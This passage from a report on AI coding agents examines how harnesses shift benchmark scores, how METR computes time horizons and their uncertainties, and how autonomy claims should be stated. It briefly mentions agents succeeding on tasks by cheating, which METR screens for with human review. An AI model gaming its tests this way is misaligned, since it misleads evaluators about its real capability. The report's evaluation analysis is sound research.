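| Experiment | What replaced what | Effect on success | Effect on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Claude Code or Codex instead of a simpler general harness | None detected | Not the main outcome |
| Liu and Han | One general coding harness instead of another | Usually within 5 points; up to 14 for particular models | From 3% more to 4 times as much |
| Vats and Golev | One general coding harness instead of another | 0 to 8 points | 1.4 to 1.8 times, or 40 times including Goose |
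| Gundlach and colleagues | Mostly a specialized harness instead of a general one | Usually higher; rankings often change | Up to 100 times |
| Starace | Planning harnesses instead of ReAct with other tools | Up to 28 points | Up to 5 times across all models and harnesses |
| Lin and colleagues | A harness tuned on the test instead of a command line | 7 points | 12% fewer tokens on another test |

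Most of these results are compatible. The experiments that found little effect on success compared harnesses that already worked well for general coding. A harness can raise scores more when the baseline lacks a useful tool or when developers built the harness for the test. Rankings are the most sensitive to the harness, because a shift of two or three points can reorder models with similar scores.

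A harness can also score poorly because of how the testers connected it to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one. In their own experiment, only switching from the weakest model to the strongest made as much difference.

The evidence is mixed on whether the harness matters less for more capable models. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the three models from other companies started with lower scores and gained more from the evolved harness than GPT-5.4 did at two of its three reasoning settings. Liu and Han found only small differences with Opus 5.5, but it already solved more than 93% of the larger set, which left little room for improvement. The differences were also small on the 45 hardest tasks, where it solved 36 or 37 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. Starace's contrary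 result came from web research and other assistant tasks, with reasoning turned off. The choice between established harnesses probably makes little difference when a leading model repairs code, but this may not hold for every kind of work.

### Why there is no fixed percentage

Even perfect measurements wouldn't show what percentage of a score comes from the harness. In Liu and Han's table, Qwen3.8-27B in OpenCode solved 70.1% of the tasks, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in mini-SWE-agent solved 81.8%. A company that upgraded from the first combination to the second would gain 11.7 points, but it couldn't divide that gain between the harness and the model.

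Changing the harness first raises the score by 9.2 points, and the new model then adds 2.5, so the harness seems responsible for 79% of the gain. Changing the model first raises the score by 13.5 points, and the new harness then lowers it by 1.8. Both calculations are correct, because the effect of each part depends on the other.

Training makes the two even harder to separate. When developers train a model on runs from a particular harness, the model learns that harness's tools and habits along with general skill. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested what happens when such models move to another harness. One open model had learned from runs in OpenHands. On SWE-bench Verified, it and the model it started from scored as follows:

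| Harness | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 25.2% | 49.7% | 24.5 points |
| Claude Code | 26.8% | 46.0% | 19.2 points |
| OpenCode | 27.6% | 35.8% | 8.2 points |
| mini-SWE-agent | 14.0% | 20.4% | 6.4 points |

The trained model was better in every harness, but in mini-SWE-agent it kept only about a quarter of its gain. Another model trained on OpenHands runs scored 8.4% in OpenCode, less than half its untrained version's score, because OpenCode couldn't parse the model's tool calls.

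Thangarajah and colleagues attribute the gaps between harnesses to training, since the untrained models' scores varied less. They did vary less in percentage points, but the difference is less clear in relative terms. One untrained model's score fell from 29.0% in OpenHands to 8.0% in mini-SWE-agent, a drop of nearly three-quarters, while the score of the trained model in the table fell by about three-fifths. Another possible explanation is that some harnesses suit weaker models better.

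Training for a harness can also damage a model's ability to work without one. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) reports a test in which models wrote a missing piece of a Python project. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 52.9% of these tasks in a single reply and none in the SWE-agent harness. The version trained for SWE-agent solved 24.5% in the harness but only 5.9% in a single reply. This damage isn't inevitable, since a 32-billion-parameter version improved greatly in the harness and lost nothing outside it.

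One model trained with reinforcement learning inside commercial-style harnesses shows a similar but much smaller effect. *LEGO-RL* (2026) compares KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev with the Qwen model it was trained from. KAT-Coder scored 3.4 points higher than the Qwen model in Claude Code, the harness its developers use to report results, and 0.4 points lower in OpenHands. The paper doesn't identify the cause, and the gaps are small enough that reruns could change them.

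Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic trains Claude inside Claude Code and adjusts Claude Code to suit Claude, which could explain why the combination did exceptionally well on one benchmark in their data. A company that controls both the model and the harness could certainly do this, and outsiders couldn't easily copy it. So far, though, leading models show little sign of depending on their maker's harness. METR found no advantage for Claude Code with Opus 4.5 or for Codex with GPT-5, and Opus 5.5 was at most slightly better in Claude Code in Liu and Han's runs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 of the 45 hard tasks in DeepSeek's own harness and between 19 and 23 in the other three. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's report on the next version, covers tests in eight configurations of six harnesses and concludes that the model isn't tied to any of them.

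### Will harnesses shrink?

As models improve, developers can remove code that made up for their weaknesses. Harnesses no longer need AutoGPT's elaborate parsing of replies, and Anthropic dropped context resets and then sprints from its design for long projects. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 on the 45 hard tasks with parts of Claude Code removed. The number of tasks it solved changed by at most one when they removed the file-editing tools, removed the shell instead, or used a version of Claude Code from a year earlier. They also cite a study by Ben Sghaier and colleagues of 35 consecutive releases of one harness. With a fixed model, the releases brought no significant improvement but nearly doubled token use.

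Gundlach and colleagues consider the possibility that future models will build whatever tools they need, but expect harnesses to remain important or become more so. They think companies will spend more on optimizing harnesses, use more models in each one and sell versions for particular industries. They acknowledge that their data can't show whether harnesses have improved over time or how much they could still improve.

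There is a strong case for shrinking a harness whose only job is to help a capable model fix a single bug. A model that can find the right file with a command line doesn't need a special search tool, and every unnecessary instruction uses tokens. Smaller models still benefit from more help. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which better context management nearly doubled a small model's score when its context window held only 20,000 tokens.

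Longer projects may keep creating new work for the harness. By November 2026, Anthropic was using one to coordinate 1,000 agents. SWE-bench tasks don't test this kind of coordination, so the small differences on that benchmark can't show that it is unnecessary. A harness can grow whether people or models write its code. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4 designed its own tools and ended up with a larger harness than it started with.

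Barbaste and colleagues see harnesses turning into platforms, with controls for company administrators and ways for other programs to use them, so the code may keep growing even if benchmark scores stop rising. Better models still need permissions and isolation, because training can make a model less likely to output a dangerous command, but only the software around the model can block it.

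## What claims of long autonomous work measure

When a harness pauses a run to ask for permission, the agent is no longer working alone, although it hasn't finished the task. A company that advertises "ten hours of autonomous work" may have ignored such pauses, or may not have timed the agent at all. People report three different quantities in hours:

- Human task length: how long a person would need to do the task.
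- Running time: how long the system ran, from the first prompt to the final result.
- Unattended time: how long the system went without human input.

A press release could truthfully give any of three durations as the time an agent "worked". Suppose a user asks a coding agent at 9:00 to replace the date calculations in an online shop's code, a job that would take an engineer new to the project about ten hours. At 9:25 the agent asks whether vouchers expire at midnight, and the user answers. At 10:40 it asks for network access, and the user approves. It finishes at 11:00. The human task length is about ten hours, the running time is two hours, and the longest unattended stretch is 75 minutes.

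An agent's running time and unattended time can also exceed the time a person would need to accomplish the same thing. If an agent repeats the same useless search for a whole weekend, both times are about 60 hours, but it has accomplished nothing that would have taken a person any time.

The three quantities also change for different reasons. A faster model shortens the running time of the same task. Switching off approvals lengthens the unattended time without improving the model. Human task length comes closer to measuring difficulty, but it depends on who does the task.

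Sometimes the most useful measure is how long people worked. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active time to speed up a program that trains a model, with help from either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Active time excludes periods when the agent works and the person does something else. This matters because, as METR's *Progress Report* (2026) notes, many developers now run agents on several tasks at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to interpret.

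### How METR calculates a time horizon

The best-known figures about long AI tasks are METR's time horizons, which Kwa and colleagues introduced in March 2025. A time horizon is a task length, measured by how long the task takes a human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organization calculates them.

METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average, as they try to finish each task as quickly as possible. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as √(2 × 8) = 4 hours long, while the ordinary average would be five. None of these people know the project beforehand, so a "two-hour task"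 is one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone familiar with the code might be much faster.

Next, METR tests the AI by combining a model with a scaffold (a harness), which it chooses using a small set of practice tasks. The agent makes six independent attempts at each task in a larger set, without help and within limits on tokens and time. A program scores each attempt as a success or a failure. METR also looks for attempts that succeeded by cheating, and human reviewers check the suspicious ones.

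Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human task length:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is 1/2. Because the formula uses logarithms, each doubling of task length changes the exponent by the same amount, whether from one minute to two or from ten hours to twenty.

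For example, take an agent with h = 12 hours and β = 0.6. To find its 80% horizon, set the probability to 0.8. The exponential then has to equal 1/4, so

0.6 × log₂(12 / t) = ln 4 ≈ 1.386

log₂(12 / t) ≈ 2.31

t ≈ 12 / 2^2.31 ≈ 2.4 hours

The same formula gives the rest of the curve:

| Human task length | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 98% |
| 2.4 hours | 80% |
| 6 hours | 65% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
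| 24 hours | 35% |
| 48 hours | 23% |

One agent can thus have a horizon of 12 hours, 2.4 hours or 8 minutes, depending on how reliable it has to be. The 8-minute figure is an extrapolation. In a note on the method's limits, METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, more than its whole set contained. But some jobs need reliability that high, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean a company can hand over every task shorter than 12 hours to the agent.

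GPT-5 had a 50% success horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its chance of success varied widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would therefore help with only some of the tasks it failed.

The time horizon also doesn't measure how long an agent runs or how long it can be left unattended. METR says, "Time horizon is not the length of time AIs can work independently." Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might take two or three hours to finish a task that takes a person 12 hours.

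METR also doesn't count a collection of small jobs as a long task. By its definition, 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because a manager could give them to 1,000 people. In a long task, later steps depend on what earlier steps revealed, as in debugging a complicated system. This distinction is useful for assessing projects with many agents, where the total work may be enormous even though no single piece was long.

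### From minutes to a work week

By early 2026, METR's tasks were becoming too easy for the strongest models. METR (2026) released a larger set in January and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and most of the new estimates fell within the earlier margins of error. Within weeks, METR reported that the new set was "nearly saturated" too. After correcting a modelling mistake in March, it estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In May, it estimated that of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. No task was longer than 30 hours, so the set had few tasks that the strongest models could not complete.

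On November 20, 2026, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds much longer tasks and some that are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The original research found a long-run doubling time of six to seven months, which pointed to a horizon of one month of working time (167 hours) by 2030. If the horizon starts at 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach 167 hours in the middle of 2027.

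The update also found that models are weaker at tasks where success is hard to define or takes a long time to confirm, such as choosing what to research next. Training by reward, which has driven progress in coding and mathematics, is harder for these tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of this kind. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

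METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, according to Faisal, while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. But METR has too few tasks that test judgment to show how fast it is improving. The work-week horizon mainly reflects performance on tasks with checkable answers.

### How precise are the horizons?

A model's measured horizon can depend heavily on a few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that only 14 tasks in METR's old task set fell in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models of the time, so one or two extra successes could raise a horizon considerably. METR's published margins of error already reflected this. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour and 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

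In a March 2026 analysis, METR (2026) removed the tasks whose descriptions and solutions were public, about 15% of the set, and Opus 4.6's horizon fell from almost 12 hours to just over seven. Almost all of the drop came from five research tasks, out of about 230 tasks in total, on which the model did very well. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on them, and METR considered the scores legitimate, but even if they are, a few tasks changed the estimate by hours.

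The human times are uncertain too. For 29% of the tasks in the old set, nobody completed the task under timed conditions, so METR relied on an expert's estimate. By METR's own analysis, 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, and 80% of single timed attempts are within a factor of three. These errors tend to inflate the horizons of the best models, because the tasks that appear longest are often those whose lengths METR overestimated. Correcting for them might lower these horizons by about 30%, although METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

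METR also leaves out people who tried a task and failed, because they often failed for reasons unrelated to its difficulty. This has the opposite effect and lowers the horizons, since someone who gives up after six hours still provides some evidence that the task takes longer than that. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in human completion times as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

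The trend is much more reliable than the individual horizons. In every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. If METR overestimated the human time for every task by the same factor, all the horizons would be too long, but they would still double at the same pace. An error that grows with task length would change that pace, for example if METR gave its hardest tasks to its fastest people. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR. This concern is greater for the new task set, where most of the human times are estimates.

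### What the curve can and can't show

The choice of curve can give a better model a shorter 50% horizon. METR changed the data for Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This hypothetical model was strictly better than the real one, but its 50% horizon was nine hours instead of 12. The real model's occasional failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, which also almost doubled the 80% horizon, to more than two hours. Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

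METR's curve assumes that each doubling in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tests this assumption by reanalyzing METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. It replaces log₂ t in METR's formula with a flexible function, f(log₂ t), fitted to the data. The fitted function was close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. A 30-minute task in METR's set was therefore barely harder for AI than a 2-minute one.

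Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new curves also predicted results on unseen tasks better. Most of this gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so the finding barely changes the estimates for today's best models. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They warn that the relationship could also be flat or steep across the longer tasks METR adds, so a jump from 20 hours to 40 may be easier or harder than one from 10 to 20.

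*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* compares four statistical models that fit the past results about equally well but give very different forecasts, so a good fit isn't enough to support a forecast. It also argues that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by about a factor of ten, partly because tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. An agent with an 80% success rate on a typical two-hour task won't necessarily succeed on 80% of all two-hour tasks, because it will always fail some of them.

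The curve also can't show whether an agent becomes less reliable during a single run, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) proves. Agents might fail more often at longer tasks because those tasks are harder from the first step, or because the risk of failure rises during the work. The paper describes the risk within a task by a number k. The risk falls over time if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1 and rises if k is above 1. If tasks also differ in overall risk, a METR-style curve is compatible with every k at least as large as the curve's slope, measured with natural logarithms. The slope in the earlier example is 0.6 / ln 2 ≈ 0.87 in those units, so the same curve could describe an agent whose risk falls slightly during a task or one whose risk rises steeply.

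This difference matters for harness design. Starting a fresh session from written notes should help if the risk of failure rises as a run goes on, but it will probably fail as well if the task was too hard from the beginning.

### Tasks with clear answers and ordinary work

METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and a program can check most of the results. Most paid work involves other people, unstated expectations and knowledge of earlier events. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when it is scored automatically. Horizons also vary between fields. They are similar for mathematics, but METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen.

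*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to mathematical programming problems, concludes that a horizon summarizes one benchmark rather than measuring a fixed property of the model. In some fields, a horizon can't summarize even one benchmark. When OpenAI tested models on freelance software jobs, their success did not correlate with the price of the job, which should roughly reflect the hours of work.

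*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates the gap using data from OpenAI and Google about how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the horizon on this internal work was about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

Those ratios are less reliable than they appear, for two reasons. Naam's comparison estimates the models' horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, rather than using METR's tests of the same models. Employees may also request tasks that are impossible, or impossible with the information they give. If a quarter of their requests were like this, even a perfect system would succeed only 75% of the time and would have no 80% horizon. Naam responds to both objections,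 but the second shows why an 80% horizon on unfiltered requests is hard to compare with one on carefully tested tasks.

The direction of the gap is easier to accept than its size. OpenAI itself reported in November that its models do worse on tasks its employees give them than on METR's original tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, including the two that scored highest on Epoch's own index.

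### Interruptions and finished projects

A time horizon does not measure how people use agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, from February 2026, comes closest to measuring unattended time. It reports how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from just under 25 minutes in October 2025 to more than 45 minutes in January 2026.

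Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, had a time horizon of nearly five hours. The two results don't conflict, because most requests to a coding agent are small, a capable agent finishes them quickly, and many users like to check the work often. The longest stretches may have grown because models improved, but also because users made more ambitious requests and learned to trust the tool. An agent that asks a sensible question after ten minutes scores worse on this measure than one that guesses and spends an hour building the wrong thing.

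Counting interruptions can also misrepresent how much human time an agent needs. Two one-hour interventions take more time than ten five-second approvals. METR expects that an agent that needs help half as often will tend to fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention may take a person longer.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures the result instead of the hours. They gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the agent's work was at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent did so on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

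GPT-6 Astra can therefore complete tasks that take a person a work week, but it matches a freelancer on only about one project in five. The two tests differ in the kind of work, in who or what judges the result, and in how good the result has to be. Knowing both results helps a buyer avoid expecting too much of the model or withholding a large programming task that it could do well. The index also doesn't measure whether an agent that fell short on a project produced something useful that a person could have finished in ten minutes.

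### What an autonomy claim has to include

All these measurements describe a system at work on particular tasks. METR's horizons belong to a model in a scaffold with a token limit, and METR's figures for Claude Code and Codex, which were hard to tell apart from those for its own scaffolds, came from systems that nobody was allowed to help. Anthropic's figures for Claude Code depend on when its users chose to step in. None of them is a property of the model alone, so a claim about autonomy has to include six things:

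- The model, including its version and any setting for how much it reasons.
- The harness, including its tools, permissions and any script that restarts it.
- The tasks, including how long they take people and who or what decides whether the result is good enough.
- The success rate, with the number of attempts behind it.
- The budget of money, tokens and time for each task.
- The human help, from preparing the task to repairing the result.

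A time horizon is a reasonable shorthand for following progress over several years. METR uses similar methods for every model, so readers can compare the figures without knowing every setting. The shorthand fails when a reader applies it to another situation. Faisal's headline, for example, says that AI can now finish "a week's worth of human work", but the article doesn't give the success rate, the harness or the budget, so a manager could easily conclude that an agent will do an employee's job for a week.

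The missing details will matter more as horizons get longer. METR describes two things a three-year horizon could mean: that an AI can replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do so with no feedback at all. METR's tasks at the time involved no conversation with people, so they couldn't distinguish between the two.

Suppose the company behind the online shop claims, "Our AI agent can work autonomously for 12 hours." It bases this on an invented but realistic test of 40 changes to its code, each of which would take an engineer new to the project about 12 hours. A complete version of the claim might be:

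"We ran version 3 of the model in our own harness, which can edit files and run tests but can't reach the internet. A script restarted the agent up to five times if the tests failed. It completed 20 of 40 changes that would each take a new engineer about 12 hours. Two engineers who hadn't seen the agent's tests judged the results. Each change had a budget of $60. A person wrote the request, and nobody helped after that."

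This is longer, but a reader can now see that the 12 hours are a human task length and that the success rate is 50%. With only 40 tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 65%. The reader can also ask what would happen without the restarts. The company might have tested four versions of the system, each of which adds something to the one before:

| What counts as "the agent" | Changes completed | Longest time without human input |
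|---|---|---|
| One session of the agent loop | 14 of 40 (35%) | 2 hours |
| With a script that restarts it | 20 of 40 (50%) | 9 hours |
| With a fixed workflow that divides each change into stages | 26 of 40 (65%) | 9 hours |
| With an engineer who repairs failed attempts | 34 of 40 (85%) | 3 hours |

The claim is false, even at a 50% success rate, if "the agent" means a model that chooses its own steps in one session, but true if the agent includes the restarts. However, no session lasted longer than two hours, and the script used tests that someone had to write to determine whether to try again. The nine hours are evidence that the whole system can recover from failure, not that the model can keep track of a task for that long.

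The fixed workflow raises the success rate further, because a programmer has already worked out how to divide up this kind of change. The company has good reason to use it, but a customer with a different kind of code might get no benefit from the same stages, and would then see a success rate closer to 50% than to 65%. Whether the workflow is part of "the agent" is partly a matter of definition, as it was for AWS's document pipeline. If the company mentions the workflow in its claim, the customer can judge whether it will work for their own code.

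The system succeeds most often when the engineer repairs its work, but that is also when it has the weakest claim to autonomy. It did not run for 12 hours without human input in any of the four versions. If each repair took 40 minutes, the shop still saved more than 11 hours of a new engineer's time on each repaired change, which may be more useful to it than an agent that works alone and fails half the time. The company has to include the engineer's 40 minutes to describe that result accurately.
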